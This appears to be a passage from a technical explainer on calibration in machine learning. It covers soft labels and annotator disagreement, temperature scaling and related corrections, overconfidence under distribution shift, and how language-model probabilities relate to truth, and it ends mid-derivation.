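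The result changes if the dataset keeps the label of one randomly chosen annotator per item. About 60 items then have the label A and 40 have B, so the loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, as it was at 0.7 for the 70/30 mix of cats and dogs. A soft label gives the same result more directly. It records the share of votes $s_k$ for each class $k$, here 0.6 and 0.4, and the loss for one item becomes

$$-\sum_k s_k \ln p_k$$

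Soft labels have two advantages over single labels drawn at random from annotators' votes. If 60% of annotators choose A for each of 100 items, the number of A labels drawn varies by about five either side of 60, while the soft labels are fixed at 0.6. Soft labels also keep the outputs of a network that memorises its training items from drifting towards 0 and 1, because the best output for each item is 0.6.

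The overconfident model would still score better on a test against majority labels. The table compares the two models on majority labels and on the choices of new annotators.

| Confidence in A | ECE, majority labels | Brier, majority labels | ECE, new annotators | Brier, new annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.24 |

Annotators are a small sample of a larger population, and the size of the sample affects how often each label wins the majority. If 60% of the population would choose A for each of a set of items, the majority label is A for 60% of the items with one annotator per item, 65% with three, 68% with five, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. A model trained on majority labels learns these percentages, so adding annotators moves its confidence further from the 60% that describes people's judgements.

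Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, prove a general version of this for logistic regression, in which the probability of a label depends on a weighted sum of the item's features. Training on every label recovers the correct weights. Training on the majority vote of $m$ annotators keeps the weights in the right proportion to each other but makes them too large by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{m}$. The larger weights raise the model's confidence without changing its predicted labels. In an experiment with 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 labels, training on all the labels gave lower classification error and better calibration than training on majority votes.

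### Calibration against a disputed label

If disagreement came only from having too few annotators, more votes would settle it. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in natural language inference, a task in which annotators read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Plank reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data. ChaosNLI, a dataset from 2020, contains items on which at most three of the original five annotators had agreed, with 100 new annotations for each.

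*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) uses about 1,500 ChaosNLI items to examine what calibration tests reward. It evaluates an "oracle" that outputs the exact shares of the human vote. The oracle always ranks the majority label first, so its accuracy is 100%, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.25. At 100% accuracy, ECE equals 1 minus the average confidence, so the majority label received an average of 75% of the votes. The other quarter went to other labels, even with 100 annotators and strict quality control. That share would be lower for typical items, since the ChaosNLI items were chosen for being contested.

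Baan and colleagues compared the oracle with RoBERTa, a language model that they had fine-tuned as a classifier. RoBERTa matched the majority label on only 74% of the items but had a better ECE, 0.14. Rescaling its confidence with a single number, a standard correction, brought the ECE down to 0.03. To measure the match with human judgement directly, they used the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares:

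$$\text{distance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - s_k|$$

When people split 60/40 in favor of A, a model that is certain of A has a distance of 0.4. RoBERTa's average distance was 0.26 before rescaling and 0.22 after it, while the oracle's was 0. Rescaling removed most of the ECE but brought the model only slightly closer to people's judgments. It left fewer items badly mismatched, but also fewer matched almost perfectly.

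The dispute is partly about what the confidence refers to. If 60% of annotators would choose A, a confidence of 0.6 in A is the right forecast of the next annotator's choice. It is too low as a forecast of the majority vote among 100 people, which A would almost certainly win. An ECE computed on majority labels tests the second kind of forecast, so a low value doesn't show that people would rarely dispute the answer.

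The distance measure's weakness is that it needs many votes per item. With only one vote on each 60/40 item, the expected distance is $0.6 - 0.2q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to A, so the distance is lowest when the model is certain of A. Baan and colleagues therefore recommend that dataset creators collect many annotations for at least a small test set.

### What soft labels add

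In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) tested soft labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck. They had 2,571 crowd workers classify the 10,000 test images, which gave about 51 judgements per image, and published the votes as CIFAR-10H. They then trained eight kinds of neural network on these images, once with the original single labels and once with the vote shares.

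With soft labels, average accuracy on the 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images rose from 83.5% to 84.5%, and the cross-entropy loss fell from 0.7 to 0.5. The networks became much less confident in their wrong answers but only slightly less confident in their right ones. On a set of less familiar images, with zebras in place of horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% and the loss fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Soft labels made the networks less confident in their errors on these images, but only narrowed the accuracy gap between the two sets from 34 points to 33.

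In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues first trained the networks on the 50,000 singly labelled images and then trained them further on CIFAR-10H. For a network called VGG, the loss measured against human votes fell from 0.71 before the further training to 0.54 with single labels and 0.34 with soft labels. Drawing one label at random from the votes on each pass through the data did almost as well, at 0.35, as the 60/40 example would predict. An ordinary test would have shown no benefit from soft labels, because the loss measured against the original single labels was 0.20 after single-label training and 0.21 after soft-label training.

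Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that where annotators legitimately disagree, the vote shares are the correct training target, not an estimate of a hidden true label. They compared the two kinds of label on ChaosNLI, on difficult images from CIFAR-10H, and on POPQUORN, a dataset of politeness ratings. Their main measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the amount by which the loss against a soft label exceeds its minimum. It is zero when the model matches the vote shares exactly, and 0.31 when the model gives A a probability of 0.9 on an item that annotators split 60/40 between A and B.

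| Dataset | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| CIFAR-10H, difficult images | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

Only the first accuracy difference is statistically significant, but all three reductions in KL divergence are. Singh and colleagues give the average reduction as 32%, but that is the figure for the images alone, and the three reductions in the table average about 20%. After soft-label training, the models' uncertainty also followed human disagreement more closely. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of the model's probabilities and the entropy of the votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

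These comparisons don't show how much of any gain in accuracy comes from the soft labels themselves. Collecting 50 new votes per image can also change which label gets the most votes, so a model may improve because the new labels are better. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They recruited 480 people to relabel images of digits, with about six people per image. Each person answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9 and could reject all ten.

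Some of the images came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and others from a synthetic set in which a program had blended pairs of digits and a neural network had supplied the label probabilities. The new votes changed the winning label for about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the synthetic ones. The next table gives the accuracy of LeNet, a small image network, on the synthetic images after training on three kinds of label, with the new human majority label counted as correct.

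| Training labels | Accuracy, unanimous images | Accuracy, disputed images | KL from human votes, disputed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probabilities | 77.7% | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| Human majority | 92.5% | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Human soft labels | 96.5% | 65.1% | 0.48 |

On unanimous images, most of the gain came from correcting the winning label. On disputed images, relabelling and soft labels each added 4.4 points of accuracy, and soft labels nearly halved the remaining KL divergence. On MNIST, where the original labels were mostly correct, relabelling alone did not help LeNet, while soft labels added two or three points. Training on the network's own probabilities as soft labels gave the worst results because they matched human doubt so poorly. Pavlovic and colleagues limit their conclusions to small networks, simple digits and this one method of generating labels.

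Six careful answers per image were enough in that experiment, but the usual three to five votes may not be. Three annotators from a population divided 60/40 will all agree 28% of the time, so many disputed items will appear unanimous. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on about 42,000 posts labelled for hate speech, with one to five votes each. Soft labels slightly improved its calibration, but it stayed highly confident on many posts the annotators had disagreed about. The yes/no/unsure format may explain part of the difference, since it let each of Pavlovic and colleagues' annotators record doubt about ten separate digits, which a single vote can't do.

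Khurana and colleagues proposed a workaround for datasets with few votes per item. For language inference, they used the 100-vote items in ChaosNLI to train a second, smaller model that predicts how a crowd would vote. The main classifier then abstains when its probabilities are far from the predicted vote. On language inference, this worked better than abstaining at low confidence, and on hate speech it worked about as well.

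### When disagreement is error

Soft labels are justified only when the minority's answer is reasonable. If an annotator misread the item or clicked the wrong button, a soft label teaches the model to doubt a correct answer. The older statistical approach treats all disagreement as error. Dawid and Skene proposed its standard model in 1979 for conflicting clinical records about patients.

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each item $i$ has one true class $t_i$, which nobody observes. Each annotator $j$ has a table of error rates $\theta^{(j)}_{kl}$, the probability of recording class $l$ when the true class is $k$. If $\pi_k$ is the share of items in class $k$, and $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave, then

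$$P(t_i = k \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

The error rates are unknown too, so a program estimates them together with the true labels. It can begin by treating the majority votes as true and counting how often each annotator disagrees with them. It uses those error rates to compute the probability of each class for every item, then recomputes the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

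Weighting labels by each annotator's accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose two classes are equally common, and one annotator is right 95% of the time while two others are right 60% of the time. The reliable annotator chooses A and the others choose B. The probability of these three labels is $0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.152$ if the true class is A and $0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.018$ if it is B, so A has a probability of 89%.

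The same votes can mean very different things under the two approaches. If 100 annotators split 60 to 40 in favour of label A, a soft label gives A a probability of 0.6. But if each annotator is an independent observer who finds the true answer 60% of the time, the odds in favour of A are $(0.6/0.4)^{20}$, or more than 3,000 to 1. The votes on that item are not enough to determine which reading is right. The second reading also depends heavily on the annotators making their errors independently. If a blurred image misleads many of them in the same way, the 100 votes are much weaker evidence than those odds suggest.

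Cheng and colleagues also give a practical argument for majority voting. Their result in favour of using every label holds when the training model describes the labelling process correctly. When it doesn't, for instance because it ignores differences in annotators' reliability, adding annotators no longer improves the predicted labels' accuracy at the same rate, but majority voting still benefits from more annotators. Majority voting is therefore safer for someone who needs only the label and cannot model the annotators well, though its confidence remains inflated.

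Soft labels can help even when a single right answer exists. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) assumed that one does, and tested their classifiers only on items that annotators had labelled with high confidence and no disagreement. On 3,221 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, with at most three annotators each, majority labels gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that weights the classes equally) of 70.2 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.237. Soft labels from a Dawid–Skene model gave 71.7 and 0.162. The best results, 75.2 and 0.099, came from soft labels that also used each annotator's stated confidence and second choice, adjusted for how often that annotator agreed with others. On a smaller dataset with ten classes, the Dawid–Skene labels did much worse than majority labels, with an F1 score of 19.6 against 67.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this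 to the dataset having many classes and few items.

Label-error audits look for mistakes in datasets that keep only one label per item. A program trains a classifier and flags items whose recorded label the classifier gives a low probability, and people review the flagged items. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used this approach in 2021 on the test sets of widely used benchmarks. It finds clear mistakes without requiring people to check every item, but the reviewers can also overrule a defensible label. MNIST labels record what the writer meant, so a digit written as a 7 is labelled 7, though Pavlovic and colleagues point out that most viewers may still see a 1. Whether that label is wrong depends on whether the system's task is to recover what the writer meant or what readers see.

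VariErr, a language-inference dataset that Weber-Genzel and colleagues published in 2024, uses annotators' explanations to try to separate errors from legitimate variation. Annotators explain each label they give, then judge in a second round whether the explanations, including their own, support the labels. A label is probably an error if the annotator who gave it now rejects it, while one the annotator still defends is better evidence of variation. This takes much more work per item than a vote, and an annotator may defend a mistake.

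Disagreement can also come from unclear instructions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled texts by hand using codebooks, the written rules that define each category. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On one task, deciding whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics, the three researchers had an alpha of only about 0.27. It rose to 0.64 after they rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. A model trained on soft labels from the first round would have learned to reproduce some of the disagreement that a better definition could remove.

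### Language models as annotators

Researchers now often use language models instead of people to label text. If the models reproduced the spread of human judgements, they would be a cheap source of soft labels. Most comparisons have checked only whether a model picks the same label as the majority of human annotators, which doesn't show whether it reproduces that spread.

Nakamura and colleagues compared labels from 13 language models with their own on 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' alpha was 0.28 and the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another mainly on texts that had divided the researchers. The researchers measured disagreement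 among the models as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that choose a label. On the seven tasks with higher agreement, this averaged 0.075 when the researchers were unanimous. When they were split, it averaged 0.250, which is roughly the value when two of the 13 models dissent.

Disagreement among different models can point to texts that need a second look. It is weaker evidence that the models disagree as much as people do, because three people can only agree or split two to one, so their split is a poor guide to how a larger group would divide.

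*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models' labels vary most on the comments where people disagree most. The study used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people using 28 categories, such as gratitude, annoyance and neutral. Four language models, two from commercial providers and two small open ones, labelled each comment 40 times, at four settings of randomness. The correlation between the entropy (spread) of a model's labels and that of the human votes was only 0.20 to 0.24. A much smaller RoBERTa classifier, trained on labels from the same dataset, reached 0.47. More randomness made the models' labels more varied but, for the better commercial model, did not improve the match with human disagreement.

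The models did best on emotions that people express in obvious words, such as gratitude and love, and worst on those that depend on context, such as approval and realization. Each comment has only three to five votes, so the human entropies are rough estimates, which limits how high any correlation can be. But this cannot explain the gap between the models and RoBERTa, because both were compared with the same votes.

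A model's written probabilities may reflect the spread of human judgments better than its labels do. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B write a probability for every category, then compared these probabilities with the single top category from the same reply. They measured the distance of each from the human vote shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. On 3,575 news sentences with five human votes each, the divergence was 0.130 to 0.162 for the written probabilities and 0.259 to 0.303 for the single labels. The written probabilities were also closer for all three models on 2,235 online comments, though by a smaller margin.

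This fits Jang and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-4o could describe a distribution that its repeated answers did not follow. But a single label is easy to beat, since any single label is far from a divided vote. The written probabilities also had no clear relation to human agreement on sentences that the models classed as "mixed" (between fact and opinion).

Wang and Li then used the models' output to estimate how categories varied across news outlets, websites and events, both with and without a few hundred human labels to correct it. The written probabilities gave smaller errors than single labels in only five of nine comparisons without the correction, but in all nine with it. Under the simpler of two correction methods, their errors were 3% to 21% smaller.

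## Why neural classifiers are overconfident and how rescaling corrects them

Majority voting can make a classifier overconfident by hiding disagreement in the labels. Training can also cause overconfidence, even when every label is right. Once a flexible network classifies all its training items correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy loss by enlarging its scores. This raises its confidence on new items without making it more accurate.

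Suppose a two-class network always scores its chosen class 2.2 above the other, which softmax turns into a confidence of 0.90. If it is right on every training item and on 90% of new ones, it is calibrated on the new ones. Doubling every score changes none of its labels, but lowers its loss on the training items and raises its loss on the new ones.

| Score gap | Confidence | Loss on training items | Loss on new items | Accuracy on new items |
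|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 90% |
| 4.4 | 0.99 | 0.012 | 0.452 | 90% |

Training minimises only the loss on the training items, so it favours the larger scores.

### From overconfident to underconfident networks

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that this no longer held for the larger networks then in use. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the five-layer LeNet had an ECE of 0.049. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but far too confident, with an ECE of 0.165. Most of the other image and text classifiers tested in the paper had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10.

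Their training curves for a 110-layer ResNet show that, late in training, the loss on test images got worse while the error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%. The network was still getting better at choosing labels, but its confidence was rising faster than its accuracy.

Guo and colleagues also varied the networks' design and found that calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers and batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises the signals inside a network during training. Calibration improved with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept improving even after the penalty passed the level that gave the best accuracy. This fits the explanation above, since smaller weights tend to give smaller scores, but Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation.

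Some later image classifiers were both more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks, notably vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found this in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* after measuring 180 classifiers from 16 families, mainly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One large vision transformer had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, whereas the two ImageNet networks in Guo and colleagues' study had ECEs of 0.055 and 0.063.

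Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated. A smaller vision transformer had an ECE of 0.010 but misclassified 19.4% of the images. In a test where a user could ignore an answer for a fixed penalty, the larger model had a lower total penalty at every setting that Minderer and colleagues tried. The amount of pretraining data did not explain much of the difference between families, so they suspected that architecture did. One ResNet-based model had the same ECE after rescaling, 0.0185, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

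*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three even newer models were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of ImageNet images but had an ECE of 0.094. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. The study covers only six models and does not identify the cause of the underconfidence. Label smoothing, a training method described below, is one possible cause, since the only model family that Minderer and colleagues found to be strongly underconfident was also the only one trained with it.

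The ImageNet results did not hold in medicine. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the models to X-rays, ultrasound and other medical images, and the convolutional networks, old and new, were better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets. The direction and size of a network's miscalibration therefore depend on how it was trained and on what data, and are hard to predict from its age or accuracy.

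### Confidence far from the training data

All these networks were tested on classes they had trained on. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks, a common type, can reach any level of confidence on inputs that resemble nothing they have trained on. Each unit in such a network passes on a positive signal unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The combinations of active and inactive units divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

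Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never return to it. As there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the score of class $k$ is

$$z_k = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The gap between the top two scores then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the confidence approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in a region, which Hein and colleagues expect of any normally trained network.

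If the gap between two classes' scores grows by 0.5 for each unit of distance, confidence is 73% at a distance of 2 and 99.995% at a distance of 20. Rescaling can't solve this problem, because if all the scores are halved, confidence still reaches 99.995% at a distance of 40. A radial basis function network is one design that avoids it. Its scores depend on closeness to training examples and fade to zero far from them, which leaves all classes about equally probable.

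Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, because pixel values have a maximum. But the CIFAR-10 network still had an average confidence of 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, compared with 0.95 on its own test images. Training it to give low confidence on noise lowered its average confidence on house numbers to 0.26 without reducing accuracy. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like its training images, its confidence stayed at 0.76.

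### Temperature scaling

If a network's confidence is too high or too low in a consistent way, a single number can correct most of the error. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose, divides every score by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For a photograph with scores of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, the probabilities are as follows.

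| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The ranking is the same at every temperature, so the network's labels and accuracy do not change. A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network, then fix its weights.
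2. Run it on labelled items that it did not train on, and record the scores.
3. Find the temperature that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss on those items.
4. Divide the scores for every future input by that temperature.

The items in step 2 must not come from the training set. The loss on training items that the network already classifies correctly keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so fitting $T$ to them would make the overconfidence worse.

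Suppose 100 held-out photographs all have the scores (4, 1, 0) for cat, dog and fox, and 74 of them show cats, 16 dogs and 10 foxes. The average loss is 0.95 at $T = 1$ and 0.75 at $T = 2$, and the second value is very close to the minimum. At the exact minimum, the average score of the correct class equals the average expected under the model's probabilities. The correct class's average score here is 3.12, and the expected average is 3.79 at $T = 1$ and 3.11 at $T = 2$. The search for the best $T$ takes a fraction of a second because $T$ is the only number to find.

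Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet from 0.165 to 0.013. It also works on the newer, underconfident models. Hekler and colleagues used it to reduce ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, lower than the 0.021 that the vision transformer reached with the same method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still recommends it as the simplest and most effective correction to apply after training.

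### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling is a simplified form of Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an earlier type of classifier. For two classes and a single score $z$, Platt scaling gives the positive class the probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

and fits $a$ and $b$ to held-out data. Temperature scaling is the case where $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$. The extra parameter can correct a network that favours one class too much, though this may change some of its labels.

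Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher original confidence should never get a lower corrected one. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. Suppose four equally large groups of answers have confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the fractions of correct answers are 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. The middle two fractions are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving corrected confidences of 0.5, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.8. Isotonic regression can fit a curve that no single temperature would fit, but it can also fit chance variation in a small sample.

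Guo and colleagues compared these methods with matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling that lets each class's score affect all the others. The table gives the ECE for five of their networks.

| Network and task | Uncorrected | Temperature | Isotonic | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.255 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.132 |
| DenseNet, ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.052 | Did not converge |
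| Averaging network, news topics | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.091 |
| TreeLSTM, positive or negative film reviews | 0.066 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.018 |

With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters to fit to 5,000 held-out images, and it made the ResNet's calibration worse. Isotonic regression did best only on the two-class task. Hekler and colleagues found that isotonic regression worked better than temperature scaling on ImageNet, but they used a version that leaves the predicted label unchanged, whereas Guo and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each class. On the medical images, temperature scaling was again more reliable.

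### Label smoothing and focal loss

Developers can also change the training so that it does less to enlarge the network's scores. Label smoothing replaces each reference label with a mixture of that label and an even spread over all $C$ classes. If the even spread has weight $\lambda$, the correct class gets a target of $1 - \lambda + \lambda/C$ and each other class gets $\lambda/C$. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss on an item is then lowest when the correct class scores about 4.5 above each of the others, and a larger gap raises the loss. Label smoothing assigns the same uncertainty to a clear photograph as to an ambiguous one, unlike soft labels from human votes.

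Focal loss keeps the original label but gives less weight to items that the network already classifies confidently. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^\gamma \ln p$$

With $\gamma = 3$, the loss is 0.087 at $p = 0.5$ and only 0.0001 at $p = 0.9$, so raising confidence further barely reduces it. Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. For the indistinguishable photographs that were 70% cats and 30% dogs, it is lowest when the network gives cats a probability of about 0.56 instead of 0.7. It improves calibration because this pull towards the middle counteracts the network's tendency to become overconfident.

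*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports the expected calibration error (ECE) of four networks on CIFAR-10. The ECE was 0.035 to 0.046 after ordinary training and 0.012 to 0.022 after training with focal loss. Temperature scaling removed most of the difference, lowering the ECE to 0.011 to 0.018 for ordinary training and 0.009 to 0.012 for focal loss.

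Minderer and colleagues judged label smoothing less favourably. Networks trained with it had the lowest ECE before rescaling, but after temperature scaling the network trained without it had the lowest ECE, on clean images and at every level of image corruption. They conclude that label smoothing only lowers confidence on every prediction, as a temperature does, but without fitting the amount to data. It is therefore most useful when no one will rescale the network afterwards.

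### Where rescaling fails

Temperature scaling uses only the scores, so two cases with the same scores always get the same confidence. In the earlier example of 40 answers at 0.6, where 90% of the medical answers but only 30% of the legal ones were right, no temperature could raise confidence in the medical answers while lowering it in the legal ones. With two classes, temperature scaling also never changes which of two cases has the higher confidence, so discrimination stays the same. With more classes, it can change the order of a few cases, but it adds no information about which answers are wrong.

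The other weakness is that the temperature is fitted to the population the held-out items came from and may not suit other data. In the example with scores of (4, 1, 0), a temperature of 2 gives a confidence of 0.74, which is right if 74% of such photographs show cats. If the camera lens gets dirty and only half of the photographs with those scores now show cats, the network is overconfident by 24 percentage points. Correcting this would take a temperature of about 5, but nobody can know that without labelled photographs from the dirty camera.

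Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this kind of distribution shift on a large scale. They fitted temperatures on clean data, then distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also replaced some of the features in Criteo, a dataset of 37 million online advertisements used to predict clicks, with random values. The table gives the median ECE across the shifted versions of each dataset, and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

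| Dataset | Median, uncorrected | Median, temperature | Upper quartile, uncorrected | Upper quartile, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| Criteo | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.149 |

On the images, temperature scaling still helped, but large errors remained under strong distortion. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks did better there. On the advertisements, temperature scaling did more harm than good. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that good calibration on ordinary test data usually does not carry over to shifted data.

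Rescaling can also worsen the calibration of underconfident models under shift. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so a model that starts out underconfident can become better calibrated as its images get worse. A temperature below 1, fitted on clean images, removes the initial underconfidence, so shift can then make the model overconfident. For one such model, EVA, Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, reports that temperature scaling barely changed one model's ECE under moderately heavy simulated cloud, from 0.400 to 0.403.

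These tests all change the inputs. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that earlier work on shift neglected changes in how people label the same inputs.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested remedies on 420 models and eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. For single models, the best remedy was to fit the correction on the held-out images plus about a tenth as many unrelated pictures of textures. Plain temperature scaling with these pictures did at least as well as a newer method designed for shift. The unfamiliar pictures probably help by raising the fitted temperature, which would also explain why calibration on unshifted images often got worse. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than those trained from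 scratch, whatever the correction.

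## How a language model turns a spread of possible answers into one statement

A base language model assigns probabilities to text, much as an image classifier assigns them to labels. The language model's probabilities estimate how a passage would continue if it came from the same sources as the training data. The training loss does not measure whether the continuation is true.

### Frequent in text is not the same as true

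Suppose 70% of the texts that discuss a question assert A, 30% assert B, and B is true. Training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, so a model that fits the text perfectly gives A a probability of 0.7. It favours the false answer, and more text of the same kind would not change that.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes three probabilities that are easy to confuse. The first is the probability that a document continues with A, for example 0.7. The second is the probability that an assistant should reply with A. If its task is to give its single best guess, and that guess is A, it should reply with A every time, however unsure it is. The third is the probability that A is true, which need not equal either of the others.

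The most common answer in the training data is often true, and training can favour true answers slightly more than their frequency alone would predict. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on data in which each problem appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that only matched frequencies would prefer the correct answer 50% of the time. A model with 86 million parameters preferred it 59% of the time when the errors were random, while models with 3.5 to 26 million did no better than chance. The proposed explanation is that correct answers fit together, so a network can compress them more easily than unrelated errors. By this reasoning, false answers that fit together would have the same advantage.

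False statements also tend to occur together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analysed a set of news articles in which about 2% of the event mentions were certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects signs of unreliability in a document can therefore predict the rest of it better.

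But this pressure towards truth is weak. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true and false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. As pretraining went on, the models switched back and forth between following what was true and what sounded true, with no steady improvement.

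### Why low loss brings calibration

A model that matches text frequencies can still be well calibrated about its answers. Testing this requires adding up the probabilities of the different wordings of each answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, puts "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" in one group. The model's confidence is the total probability of its largest group, and the model is counted as right if that group matches the reference answer. Semantic entropy uses the same grouping but measures the spread over all the groups.

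Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every wording in the largest group by 0.643, then rescaling the total to 1, lowers the confidence to $0.45/(0.45+0.30) = 0.6$. The part of the loss that depends on the choice of group falls from 0.696 to 0.673 per question, and the part that depends on wording stays the same. A simple adjustment would therefore lower the loss of a model miscalibrated in this way.

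Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated by meaning if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss, where the size of the adjustment may depend only on the model's confidence. They then assume that pretraining already makes every easily learned improvement. Earlier theory on neural networks supports this assumption but does not prove it for language models.

The adjustment is not always easy to learn, because the model produces text one token at a time. Let $c$ be the factor applied to the largest group, 0.643 in the example, and let $g$ be the chance that an answer ends up in that group if it continues with a given token. The adjusted probability of the token is then

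$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{token}) \propto p(\text{token}) \times (c\,g + 1 - g)$$

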